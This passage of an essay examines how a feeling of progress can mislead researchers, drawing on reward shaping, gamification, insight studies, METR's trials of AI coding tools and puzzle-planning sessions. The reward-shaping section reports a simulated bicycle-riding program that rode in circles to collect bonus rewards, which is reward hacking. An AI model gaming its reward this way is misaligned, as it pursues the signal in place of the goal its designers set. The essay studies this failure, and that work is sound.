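| 3 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.99 |

Her wins are real and her arithmetic is correct. She is overconfident only because she underestimated how often she would have won anyway. With the correct figure, she would need 47 wins in a row to be as confident as she is after five.

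That estimate is easy to get wrong, because she has to imagine in some detail what would happen if her approach were irrelevant. It is more natural to ask whether she would expect these results if she were on the right track. She would, but she would also expect nearly the same results if she weren't.

She would learn more from a failure than from a win. With the correct figures, an attempt fails with probability 0.1 if the approach bears on the target and 0.2 if it doesn't, so one failure halves the odds that it does. If her sixth attempt failed, the probability would drop to about 0.28, slightly below where she started.

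Wins on neighbouring problems can still be strong evidence. In the example, if an irrelevant approach would succeed only 30% of the time, then 0.99 is the right answer and she should be delighted. People who disagree about whether tractable work is real progress may accept all the same results and differ only on how often an irrelevant approach would succeed.

The calculation also treats the researcher's wins as independent, but they involved similar questions, the same graders and, with one exception, the same model. Faults of this kind may be easy to train away. If so, her first win makes the others more likely whether or not the approach is relevant to the target problem, and the later wins add less evidence than the calculation assumes.

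In the extreme case, the first win guarantees the next four. The probability of five wins is then 0.9 if the approach bears on the target and 0.8 if it doesn't, the same as for a single win. Five wins therefore raise her estimate from 0.30 to only about 0.33. In less extreme cases, the evidence from each new win depends on how probable it was under each hypothesis, given the earlier wins, so a win she could have predicted under either one should change her estimate very little.

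Another group got the same result on a different model, which ruled out the possibility that her method worked only because of a quirk of her model. But that group also used questions that people could grade, so the two successes share at least one cause.

### Bonuses for going in circles

The feeling of progress also affects what people do next. A result from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, shows how rewarding progress can go wrong.

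In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described training a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it was rewarded on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and not punished on the rest.

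In the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives a small example of the problem. The bicycle loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for the last step to the goal. To speed up learning, someone adds a bonus of 3 points for every move toward the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1 point overall. With no time limit, the bicycle earns more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

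Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a remedy in 1999. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which would normally be higher for states nearer the goal. The bonus for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ is then

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that sets how much a reward one step later is worth compared with the same reward now. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and Ng, Harada and Russell proved that bonuses of this form do not change which policy is best.

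In the bicycle example, take γ = 1 and let the potential rise by 3 with each step forward. The bicycle gains 3 for going forward and loses 3 for going back, so a round trip costs it 2 points, exactly as it did before anyone added bonuses. The same cancellation happens on longer routes. If the bicycle passes through states *s*₀, *s*₁ and so on up to *s*ₙ, its discounted bonuses add up to

γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀),

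because the potential of every state in between is added at one step and subtracted at the next. When γ is below 1, the first term shrinks towards zero as the journey goes on. When γ is 1 and every journey ends at the goal, the first term is the same for all of them. Either way the total depends on where the bicycle started and not on the route, so the bonuses can't make a bad route better than a good one.

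Other bonuses can change the best policy, but they don't always. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that the 1999 proof of the converse is partial and depends on an assumption about how actions lead from one state to another. In any given task, some other changes to the rewards may also be harmless, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all of them.

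### The same bonuses for people

In *Helping people make better decisions using optimal gamification*, Lieder and Griffiths tried both kinds of bonus on people. Their online participants flew an aeroplane between six cities, and each flight won or lost a fixed number of points. The only profitable circuit made 10 points in total, with one flight that won 140 and three that lost 30, 70 and 30. Most people without bonuses missed it because they avoided the flight that lost 70.

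One group received a bonus of 50 for each flight that took them closer to the most valuable city, with no penalty for flying away from it. The bonuses drew them into a different circuit, which won 140 and lost 70 twice, for a profit of zero. Each circuit included two flights that earned the bonus, but the unprofitable one took three flights instead of four, so it earned bonuses faster. Not counting the bonuses, this group lost a median of 21.25 points per trial, no improvement on the 18.75 lost by people without bonuses. Practice didn't help, and in one city they chose the right flight less often in the last five trials than in the first five.

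For another group, Lieder and Griffiths used the formula from the 1999 theorem and set each city's potential to the most a player could expect to earn from there. The best flight then always showed the highest number, so players had to look only one flight ahead. They won a median of 5 points per trial. When the potential was a rough estimate based on the distance to the most valuable city, players lost a median of 5 points, which was still much better than players did without bonuses.

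In 2019 Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues applied the method to a task more like ordinary work. They gave people a to-do list of five daunting writing assignments and offered $20 to anyone who finished all five by a distant deadline. Some people also earned points for each assignment in proportion to how much closer it brought them to the $20. About 85% of them finished, compared with 56% of the others. Giving every assignment the same number of points made no difference. The proportional points helped mainly by getting people to complete the first assignment, because nearly everyone who did then finished the rest.

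The last experiment is the most relevant to researchers. People had ten tasks, five from a project worth $20 and five equally difficult ones from a project worth $1. Without points, 33% spent time on the $1 project, compared with 11% when points reflected each task's long-run value and 42% when they reflected only its length. The experiment doesn't establish that points for length were worse than no points, but they didn't steer people away from the $1 project.

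### Feelings as bonuses

Carver and Scheier's formula has something in common with a well-designed bonus. If a researcher's feelings follow *k*(*v* − *v*∗), then over a period of length *t* they add up to

*k*(total reduction in the gap − *v*∗*t*).

Losing progress feels as bad to a researcher as making it feels good, so she gets no lasting pleasure from going back and forth on a single problem. In practice she would probably enjoy it even less, since Amabile and Kramer found that setbacks affected people more strongly than progress did.

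But when her count reaches 20, she can write a harder test set on which the model gives 180 bad answers. The increase doesn't feel like a setback, because it is the start of a new project. She can then enjoy bringing the count down again, and could repeat this every year for the rest of her career. Like the bicycle, she is rewarded for moving forward and isn't penalized for going back. Each test set may really be closer to the target problem than the one before, in which case she is making progress, but she would enjoy the work about as much if she weren't.

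The analogy also fails because Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem applies to a learner that still receives the original reward. The bicycle still gets its 100 points if it reaches the goal, which is why even a badly chosen potential leaves its best policy unchanged. The alignment researcher gets no such signal from the target problem. The theorem also concerns what is best in the long run, and a person who goes by how each week feels may not choose that, even when the bonuses have the right form.

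Even while going in circles, a researcher picks up skills and ideas, and some of them may turn out to be what the target problem needs. Unlike the bicycle program, she can also stop and ask where she is heading.

The largest difference is who sets the bonuses. Lieder and his colleagues could award useful points because they knew what each task was worth. To do the same for the researcher, someone would have to know how much closer each of her results brings her to solving the target problem, which the bridging claim doesn't establish.

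## Experiments on artificial progress and on feeling close to an answer

Lieder and his colleagues gave people points that indicated which task was worth doing. A car wash gave some of its customers a head start toward a reward. The head start contained no useful information, but it still made those customers more likely to earn the reward.

### Two free stamps

In *The Endowed Progress Effect* (2006), Joseph Nunes and Xavier Drèze describe a trial in which a car wash gave out 300 loyalty cards. Customers got a stamp for each wash they paid for, and a full card earned them a free wash. Half of the cards had eight blank spaces. The other half had ten spaces with two already stamped, so both groups had to pay for eight washes. Over nine months, customers redeemed 19% of the cards with eight spaces and 34% of the cards with the head start.

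Both groups of customers had to buy the same number of washes for the same prize, so the comparison isolates the effect of how far along they seemed to be. A new card with the head start was 20% full, while an ordinary one was empty. After four paid washes the first was 60% full and the second 50%, with four washes left on each. Nunes and Drèze called the result the endowed progress effect. Anyone could count the blank spaces, so the appearance of progress can apparently keep people going even when they believe nothing false.

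With 150 cards of each kind, the gap of 15 percentage points has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the effect is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. Some customers may also have come back because the two stamps felt like a gift. Ran Kivetz, Oleg Urminsky and Yuhuang Zheng published a similar result from a café in the same year. Customers who started with two stamps on a twelve-space card bought the ten coffees they needed faster than customers with an empty ten-space card. That supports the finding, though gratitude could explain it too.

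A first result may affect a researcher as the stamps affected these customers. She may still have all the hard work on the target problem ahead of her, but she now has a project under way. That helps her if persistence will finish the project. Unlike the customers, who could see how many spaces they had left to fill, a researcher on a hard problem usually can't tell how much work remains.

### Progress as a licence to relax

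Perceived progress can also make people reduce their effort. Fishbach and Dhar (2005) argue in *Goals as Excuses or Guides* that people with several goals treat progress on one as permission to turn to another.

In the first study, 45 female students who wanted to lose weight coloured in part of an arrow to show how far they were from their ideal weight. The arrow ended at 5 pounds for some and 25 for others. A woman with 4 pounds to lose would colour 80% of the short arrow but only 16% of the long one, so the long one would make her seem nearly there. Each woman then chose a chocolate bar or an apple as a parting gift. Of the women with the long arrow, 85% chose the chocolate, compared with 58% of those with the short one. The women with the long arrow had marked a larger gap on average, 11.67 pounds compared with 3.92, so their choices seem to have followed how big the gap looked rather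 than how big it was.

Another study had 40 students write down how long they had studied the day before, on a form that someone else appeared to have started filling in. Students who saw an earlier entry of 30 minutes felt they were making more progress than those who saw one of five hours, and they were more interested in going out, watching television and having fun. Both groups had studied for about three hours.

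People may even relax because of progress they haven't made yet. Fishbach and Dhar questioned 52 students on their way into or out of a university gym. Those going in expected to gain more from their workout than those coming out thought they had gained, and were also more interested in a fatty dinner that night. Exercise may change people's appetites, so this is weak evidence that expecting progress makes people relax. Still, an alignment researcher who plans to test her bridging claim next year might feel entitled to spend this year on another round of training examples.

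Customers with a head start pursued their goal more, while dieters who felt further along pursued theirs less. Another of Fishbach and Dhar's experiments suggests how both could be true. They asked 50 students to imagine, for example, studying hard all day. Half said whether they would feel committed to their academic work, and half whether they would feel they had made progress. All then rated how likely they would be to go out with friends that night. Across this and two similar questions, about saving and health, the students who had thought about progress were more inclined to do something that conflicted with the goal, by 4.73 to 3.97 on a seven-point scale. So people can take the same day's work as a sign that they care about a goal or that they have done enough for now.

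A stamped card may encourage the first reading, because it shows a customer that she has begun. The rewards also differ. A card with seven of its eight stamps is worth nothing, whereas a dieter who has lost most of the weight keeps the benefit and can eat a chocolate bar without undoing it. She may still reach her ideal weight, since Fishbach and Dhar recorded only a single choice, while the car wash experiment tracked purchases over nine months.

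Fishbach and Dhar's samples were small, and several of their results only just reach statistical significance. The results are better evidence that a feeling of progress can lead people to relax than of how large this effect usually is.

Weick advised people to break large problems into small wins. Concrete subgoals make progress easier to see, and Fishbach and Dhar suggest that this may help people who take each success as a sign of commitment but hinder people who take it as progress. They did not test this idea.

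### Getting warmer

None of these experiments tested whether people judged correctly how close they were to an answer. Psychologists have studied this with *warmth ratings*, in which people solving a problem report at intervals how close they feel to the answer. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, gave people one problem at a time. Every 15 seconds the experimenter made a click, and the solver put a slash through a new three-centimetre line that ran from cold on the left to hot on the right. The slashes recorded whether the solver felt she was approaching the answer steadily, suddenly or not at all.

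Some of the problems were *insight problems*, which people tend to solve by suddenly seeing them differently. In one, water lilies double in area every 24 hours and take 60 days to cover a lake, and the solver has to say on which day they cover half of it. Counting forward from the first day doesn't help. The answer is day 59, because the lilies double on the last day. The other problems, such as school algebra, can be solved step by step.

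As Metcalfe and Wiebe recount, Janet Metcalfe had already collected warmth ratings on insight problems and anagrams for *Premonitions of insight predict impending error* (1986). On 78% of the problems that people got right, their ratings rose by no more than one point on a ten-point scale over the whole time they worked. Before wrong answers, the ratings rose more gradually and steadily, so people who felt themselves getting warmer were often about to make a mistake.

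The strength of this warning depends on how often warmth rose before wrong answers, which the 78% figure doesn't measure. Warmth rose by more than one point before 22% of the right answers. If, for example, it did so before 60% of the wrong ones, the likelihood ratio would be 0.22/0.60, or about 0.37, and a solver who noticed such a rise should cut the odds that she was right to a little over a third of what they were.

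Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016), in *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, suggest that warmth may have risen before mistakes because of the rules of the earlier experiments. Participants could give an answer only once they were confident in it, so someone with a plausible but imperfect answer had to talk herself into it, and her ratings rose as she did. If that is right, the ratings reflected her growing willingness to settle for the answer.

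The 1986 study had no routine problems for comparison, so Metcalfe and Wiebe added some. Their first experiment had 26 volunteers, 19 of whom gave usable ratings, and their second had 73 students, 39 of whom did. When people solved a routine problem correctly, their warmth ratings tended to climb gradually, whereas on correctly solved insight problems the ratings tended to stay fairly flat until the answer came.

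Metcalfe and Wiebe measured the difference with gamma, a rank correlation. Here, leaving out ties, gamma is the share of comparisons in which warmth climbed more steeply on the routine problem minus the share in which it climbed more steeply on the insight problem. By one of their two measures of the climb, gamma averaged .26 in the first experiment and .35 in the second. A gamma of .35 means that warmth climbed more steeply on the routine problem in about two-thirds of these comparisons and on the insight problem in about one-third.

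The students in the second experiment were also poor at forecasting which insight problems they would solve. Before starting, they ranked five problems of each kind by how likely they were to solve them. The correlation (gamma) between ranking and success was .40 for algebra and .08 for insight problems, the latter statistically indistinguishable from guessing. They expected to solve 59% of the insight problems and solved 34%. They were overconfident about algebra too, expecting to solve 73% and solving 55%.

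Other people's results were a much better guide to whether a student would solve a problem. Metcalfe and Wiebe ranked the problems by how many students had solved each one, and this ranking predicted an individual's success with a gamma of .77 for insight problems and .60 for algebra. For an unsolved research problem, the only such record is of failed attempts.

These warmth patterns come only from problems that people eventually solved. In algebra, warmth rose before right answers, but the patterns don't show how often it also rose before wrong ones, and someone midway through a problem doesn't yet know whether her answer will be right.

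Even so, the contrast matters to a researcher choosing between problems. Work on a neighbouring problem is often like algebra: she knows what to try next and can feel herself getting closer. The target problem may need a new way of looking at it, and she might feel cold until shortly before she solved it. If she chose by warmth, she would pick the neighbouring problem even if she was about to solve the target problem. Or the target problem may have no solution of the kind she is looking for. Metcalfe and Wiebe mention Euclid's fifth postulate, which mathematicians long hoped to derive from his other assumptions. No such derivation exists, so anyone who felt close to finding one was mistaken.

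### Sudden answers and right answers

A sudden "aha" has been a more reliable sign of a correct answer than slowly rising warmth. Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe showed 51 students 15-second videos of 32 magic tricks, and the students could watch each video up to three times. They stopped the video when they thought they knew how the magician had done the trick, wrote down their explanation, and reported whether it had come with an aha, which the experimenters had described as a solution that appears out of nowhere. Two professional magicians marked the explanations.

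Hedne and colleagues had 971 explanations left after excluding eight students who never reported an aha, and other unusable trials. Of the explanations that came with an aha, 57% were correct, compared with 37% of the rest. Students reported an aha with 39% of their correct explanations and 22% of their incorrect ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. An aha is therefore useful evidence of being right, but far from conclusive. Someone who starts with a 43% chance of being right, the average in this experiment, should raise it to 57% after an aha.

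People gave the aha feeling more weight than that. Their average confidence was 74 out of 100 when they were wrong and had felt an aha, the same as when they were right and hadn't. Wrong explanations that came with an aha were also harder to dislodge. In a multiple-choice test straight after each trick, people who had been wrong said they had picked the option closest to their own explanation 63% of the time if it had come with an aha, and 51% if it hadn't.

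Hedne and colleagues also suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to accuracy after an aha, but their evidence is mixed. Confidence separated right from wrong better than chance only for explanations without an aha, yet the difference between explanations with and without one was not statistically significant. The 1987 results would also suggest that warmth climbs differently before the two kinds of explanation, but Hedne and colleagues found no such difference. That comparison used only 212 trials, each with three or four ratings, so it could easily have missed one.

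Other studies have found a stronger link between aha moments and correct answers. *Insight and the selection of ideas* (Laukkonen, Webb and colleagues, 2023) reports that solutions with an aha were correct 92% of the time in data from four experiments with word puzzles, picture puzzles and blurred images. In *Getting a grip on insight* (Laukkonen, Ingledew and colleagues, 2021), participants squeezed a device that measures grip strength when they felt an aha. They unintentionally squeezed harder when the feeling was stronger, and the harder squeezes tended to go with correct solutions. This held for problems that people solve without being aware of the steps. *Insight with stumpers* (Ross and Vallée Tourangeau, 2022) cites a collection of studies in which the link ranges from moderate to very large, although the researchers who assembled the collection could not reproduce the link with their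 own visuo-spatial puzzles.

Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen propose in *The Eureka Heuristic* that an aha can predict the truth because it reflects how well a new idea fits with what a person already knows, including things she can't put into words. People can therefore use it as a quick test of an idea's quality. On this account, the feeling is only as reliable as the experience behind it, so experts should trust it more than novices should, but less than usual when they are in a new situation.

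Experimenters can induce false insights by priming people. Laukkonen, Webb and colleagues describe a study in which people read a list of related words and then solved an anagram that seemed to belong with them but didn't. They had far more false insights than people who hadn't been primed. An alignment researcher who has spent a year on questions that graders can mark has also primed herself, and an idea about a highly capable model might feel right to her because it fits that year's work.

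*Aha moments correspond to metacognitive prediction errors* (2026) describes two large preregistered experiments that link the aha feeling to errors in people's predictions about their own problem solving. This resembles Carver and Scheier's idea that people feel good when they progress faster than they expected. If this account is right, the strength of an aha may depend partly on how little the solver expected to succeed.

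In *Moment of (Perceived) Truth*, Webb, Laukkonen and colleagues warn against concluding that insights are generally correct. They compare this to calling cars safe without knowing where and how people are driving them. Psychologists designed many of the puzzles used in insight studies so that solving them correctly would produce an aha feeling, so some of the link between the feeling and correctness comes from the puzzles themselves. Some people may also be more prone to the feeling than others, whether or not they are right.

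Famous examples from mathematics have a similar problem, because mathematicians have less reason to tell interviewers about a flash of certainty if it later proved wrong. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen quote Yitang Zhang, who proved a major result about the gaps between prime numbers, as saying he "immediately knew that it would work". Several months of checking then showed that his feeling was right. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen use the term *insight fallacy* for concluding that an idea is true solely because it came with an aha.

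### Certainty that spreads to another claim

An aha moment can also make people more certain of something they haven't solved. In one experiment that Laukkonen and colleagues review, participants read statements such as "ithlium is the lightest of all metals", unscrambled the jumbled word, and judged whether the statement was true. They rated statements as truer when they had solved the anagram than when they ran out of time and the experimenters revealed the word. The difference was largest when solving the anagram had produced an aha moment.

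Laukkonen (2018), in *The Phenomenology of Truth*, found that an induced aha moment could also make a false claim seem true. Prior knowledge can't easily explain this result, though it could explain the effect for true statements. Someone who already knows that lithium is the lightest metal will find the word easier to unscramble, and would have called the statement true anyway. Laukkonen and his colleagues later ran three experiments, with more than 4,000 people in total, using statements that nobody can look up, such as "free will is a powerful illusion". They found that irrelevant aha moments increased belief in the statements.

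Experimenters can decide who gets an anagram but not who solves it with a flash of insight. People who do might differ in some other way from people who don't, for instance by being in a better mood, which leaves some doubt about the cause. Still, related experiments found similar effects. Dougal and Schooler had people memorise 60 words and later solve anagrams, and found that people were more likely to think they remembered a word if they had just worked it out. In a study by Topolinski and Reber, solutions seemed truer when they appeared sooner after the problem.

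These experiments are the closest in this literature to the alignment researcher's situation. Participants succeeded at a small task, felt certain, and became more confident in a larger claim that the task did nothing to support. Her bridging claim is also a larger claim, but her result gives it some support, so her mistake would be overestimating how much.

The anagrams were part of the statements, so the aha came with the claim, but the researcher gets most of her good news while working alone with a spreadsheet, when she may not be thinking about the bridging claim. She is more likely to have both in mind when she gives a talk or writes the introduction to her paper, where she explains why a lower count of bad answers matters for trustworthy AI. Webb and colleagues suggest that a charismatic speaker could make a speech more convincing by including moments that give the audience an aha,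 and a good research talk has many of them.

### From minutes to years

Participants in the warmth and magic-trick experiments had at most about ten minutes for a problem, while a researcher has years to check an idea, reconsider it and hear her colleagues' objections. Laboratory participants typically judged a claim soon after solving an anagram and had no chance to change their minds, whereas Zhang spent months checking. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how long a misplaced feeling of certainty lasts. But a researcher can also spend those years hiring people, winning grants and building a reputation on her idea, which could make her less willing to drop it than a student who has misjudged a magic trick.

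The experimenters also knew the answers to the puzzles, which they needed in order to judge which feelings were accurate. Sessions in which alignment researchers worked on a puzzle game used more suitable people, but the game's levels had solutions too. Nobody knows the answer to the problem an alignment researcher ultimately wants to solve, so no psychologist could score her warmth ratings on it.

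The finding that people misjudge how close they are to an answer applies to research more readily than the finding that aha moments tend to be right. If people misjudge their closeness on a four-minute puzzle with a known answer, they can surely do so on a problem that nobody has solved. The accuracy of aha moments may depend on the solver having relevant experience, and a researcher who works on systems that don't exist yet has little of it.

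Ormerod and Ross argue that insight researchers have themselves moved to a related problem, studying how it feels to solve insight problems instead of how people solve them. In their view, the field has left open how anyone arrives at new understanding.

A closer test of misleading progress would give people a hard puzzle and let them spend time on easier ones that look related. Some of the easier puzzles would help with the hard one and some wouldn't, and people would give warmth ratings for the hard puzzle throughout. If those ratings rose as much after successes on the unhelpful puzzles as on the helpful ones, people would be mistaking progress on one problem for progress on another.

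## Felt progress compared with measured progress in skilled work

Laboratory participants spend only a few minutes on unfamiliar puzzles, so they unsurprisingly misjudge how close they are to an answer. People know their tasks at work far better, so their sense of progress ought to be more accurate. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, incidentally tested this in a trial of how much AI tools speed up experienced programmers.

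### Slower but feeling faster

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The trial used tasks they already wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. Developers first forecast how long each task would take with and without AI tools. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on it, and they reported how long it took when they finished.

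The developers completed 246 jobs, some with access to the AI tools of February to June 2025 and some without. They forecast that AI would reduce the time jobs took by 24%, and afterward they estimated a 20% reduction. Jobs actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. But even a 2% slowdown would mean that people who felt 20% faster were slower.

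The developers had a fair idea of which jobs would be long. Their forecasts had a correlation of about .6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it. They were wrong about the difference AI made, which is harder to learn from experience. A developer who spends two hours fixing a bug with AI never finds out how long the same bug would have taken without it. Each developer did only about 15 jobs, which took anywhere from minutes to hours, so a 19% difference would have been hard to spot even in her own records.

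The alignment researcher has the same difficulty when she estimates how often an irrelevant approach would have succeeded on her neighbouring problem.

The developers may have kept their earlier opinion because they had no comparison to go on. Their estimate moved by four percentage points, when it should have moved by 43. Economists and machine-learning experts, who had done none of the jobs, predicted savings of 39% and 38%, so people could evidently overrate the tools without using them in the trial. The developers may also have judged how fast the work went by how hard it felt, which would be a case of attribute substitution. Some found that working with AI took less effort, and screen recordings show that developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code when they could use it. This explanation is a guess, and Becker and colleagues class the evidence on whether developers traded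 speed for ease as unclear.

The mistaken feeling probably affected what the developers did. They could work without AI on any task, so anyone who noticed it slowing them down could have stopped using it. One developer reported wasting at least an hour on an AI solution before discarding it and writing the code himself. Becker and colleagues list overoptimism as one of five likely causes of the slowdown.

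### What became of the slowdown

The slowdown finding is now out of date. In August 2025 METR started a larger experiment with newer tools, 57 developers (ten of them from the first trial) and more than 800 jobs. In February 2026, METR (2026) announced that the results were unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers would not work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part told METR that they had held back jobs they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the jobs on which AI was not allowed. Lower pay may have made this worse, since METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long any one job had taken.

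In the raw figures, jobs took returning developers 18% less time with AI and new developers 4% less, although both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thought these figures probably understated the speed-up, because the missing jobs tended to be the ones on which developers expected AI to help most. It judged that AI was likely speeding developers up by then.

Developers' feeling that AI helps them was wrong in early 2025 and may well be accurate now. But the feeling is weak evidence that AI has started to help, because developers had it even when AI was slowing them down. It also made the follow-up study unreliable, because a fair test required developers to do half their work without AI, and many of those most convinced that it helped weren't willing to.

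In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers about how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median reported gain in speed was threefold, meaning their tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. The median reported gain in the value of their work to them, their team or their leaders was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

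These answers can differ because people take on different tasks when they have AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard for her data. Building it by hand would have taken her much longer, but it isn't that important to her project and she might otherwise have skipped it. A researcher who moves to a neighbouring problem can also overestimate her progress if she judges her year by how quickly the results came.

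METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR suggests that they may have lowered their estimates because they knew about the 2025 trial. This could have made them more accurate or led them to overcorrect. They may also do different kinds of work, or be less able to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR weakly favours the view that its staff were more accurate. If so, people can correct for this sort of error once they know about it, but the survey can't show whether the staff corrected by the right amount.

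Seven respondents put their increase in value at ten times or more on at least two of the questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The survey is weak evidence about workers in general because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, similarly found that positive effects were more common in findings based on people's perceptions than in objective or statistically tested ones. The comparison mixes studies of different people doing different tasks, so it doesn't establish that the same person would feel faster than she was. The 2025 trial was the only study METR knew of that had gathered both survey and field-experiment data on the same people with the same measure.

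### Practice without feedback

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with 2,691 American adults, using much smaller tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or finding a spelling mistake. Every task took less than five minutes to do unaided.

In the first study, people could consult a chatbot or work alone. They used the chatbot on 47% of the tasks, while a separate group had predicted 33%. The chatbot did not save them significant time, and people who worked alone reported slightly less mental effort.

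The second study compared predictions from one sample with results from another, in which chance decided who used the chatbot.

| | Predicted time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With the chatbot | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

The actual saving was not statistically significant, and on the easier half of the tasks the chatbot made people ten seconds slower. As in METR's trial, people had a good idea of how long their work took unaided but misjudged how long it would take with the AI. Just writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than people had expected the whole task to take.

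The third study tested whether experience would correct the error, and found that a little experience with the chatbot made it worse. Some of the 592 participants did two tasks with the chatbot, some did two alone, and a control group filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot. People who had started with the chatbot chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although people who chose the chatbot took about seven seconds longer than people who didn't.

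However, participants had only two tasks to learn from and couldn't see the timer. People who practised for months and checked their times might well improve. Yu and colleagues also accept that some participants may have stayed with the chatbot out of inertia.

The error seems partly specific to AI. People in the study by Yu and colleagues predicted that help from another person would save them only about 11 seconds, which is a reason not to read the study as evidence that people overrate every kind of progress. The predictions in the second study also came from people who hadn't yet done the tasks, so the 55.7 seconds measures what they expected, not how the work felt.

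### Plans for a puzzle game

Programmers and survey participants differ from alignment researchers, whom Raymond Arnold observed directly while testing a planning workshop. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* (Arnold, 2024) describes how he asked three junior alignment researchers to play *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game that people normally solve by moving things around to see what happens. They had to write a complete plan for a level before making any moves, and estimate how likely it was to work.

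Each of them studied a hard level, decided that it was impossible unless some doubtful assumption about the game was true, and gave that assumption a probability of about 70%. When the plan failed, they found another doubtful assumption and gave it about 70% as well. All nine predictions they made this way were wrong. One of them eventually lowered the estimate to 60%, which was the only sign of learning.

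Their reasoning had some basis, because the game's designers make sure that every level has a solution. If a player has ruled out everything else, the remaining assumption must be true. The mistake was to treat not seeing another way as proof that there wasn't one. The same reasoning is weaker when a researcher applies it to an unsolved problem, because the problem may have no solution.

Nine misses sound damning. If each prediction really had a 70% chance of being right, and they were all independent, the probability of nine misses would be

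0.3⁹ ≈ 0.00002,

or about one in 50,000. But each person made three guesses about the same level, and someone who has misunderstood a level will probably go on misunderstanding it. If each person's three guesses always succeeded or failed together, the probability would be 0.3³, or about one in 37. The predictions also came from levels hard enough to stop them. Two of the three had got through the first levels without much difficulty, and those successes aren't in the count.

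Arnold later repeated the exercise with a mix of younger and more experienced people in AI safety, several of whom leaned pessimistic. Arnold thought this group did better overall. One person got the plan right the first time, and another failed but had given a suitably low estimate. A third made three attempts, each with about 50% confidence, and went wrong each time in ways that surprised them. A calibrated person would fail three such attempts in a row one time in eight, so that record is unremarkable.

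This evidence is very weak because it is one organiser's account of a handful of people, with no comparison group or fixed procedure. The second group may have done better because of their experience, their pessimism, the levels they played or luck. Arnold himself points out that puzzles are deliberately counterintuitive but also clearer than real research, and that players know when they have finished. The sessions are still worth knowing about because the participants do alignment research and wrote down their probabilities, so their confidence can be compared with their results.

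Arnold also noticed that he tended to put his effort wherever he felt he was making progress, which is closer to the alignment researcher's situation. Some objects in a level are easy to move into promising positions, and he would spend a long time arranging them before discovering they had nothing to do with the solution. In other games he would make a series of choices that each gained him ten units of production, then reach a stage that required a hundred. The gains were real, but finding a hundred units would have taken a different way of thinking from the start.

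Arnold tried several approaches to a physics puzzle, built models and made estimates, and the work felt productive. But he got the wrong answer, while his study partner, who relied more on thought experiments, got the right one. Arnold concluded that his feeling of progress hadn't matched "the sort of progress that mattered", which he learned only because the puzzle had an answer he could check.

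### Easy patients

Arnold's account of traction is one person's impression, but hospital records show skilled people favouring easier work. *Task Selection and Workload* (KC, Staats and colleagues, 2020) used six years of data from an emergency department. According to the Kenan Institute's *Task Selection and Workload in the ER*, the study examined how busy doctors choose among the non-urgent patients in a full waiting room.

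Harvard Business School investigated other papers by Francesca Gino, one of this paper's four authors, and concluded that she had committed academic misconduct. The university revoked her tenure in 2025, as The Harvard Crimson reported. Gino denies the allegations and sued Harvard. A judge dismissed all eight of her claims in November 2026 without deciding whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). She has since asked the judge to reconsider his dismissal of one claim (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

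Many Co-Authors is a website that records who collected the data for Gino's joint papers. Her three co-authors on this paper stated there that she had no part in collecting the hospital data, and Staats added that she hadn't analysed or reviewed them either. She was responsible for the paper's laboratory experiment, and none of the three ever had its raw data. That experiment is the source of the paper's claim that people choose easier tasks partly for the sense of progress they get from finishing them. The claim fits the progress principle well, but nobody should rely on it until someone has repeated the experiment. The hospital findings don't depend on the experiment.

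When the department got busier, doctors tended to pick easier patients. Once they adjusted for case complexity, KC and colleagues found that doctors who favoured easy patients had lower throughput, even though they appeared to get through more patients in a shift. Suppose, with invented figures, that one doctor sees 12 simple cases in a shift, while another sees six simple cases and three that each take three times as much work. The second doctor has seen only nine patients but has done the equivalent of 15 simple cases.

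The doctors' choices may still have been sensible at the time. A quick case frees a bed, and favouring easy patients helped doctors manage the variation in how long patients took. The data are observational, so other features of those doctors or shifts could explain part of the lower throughput.

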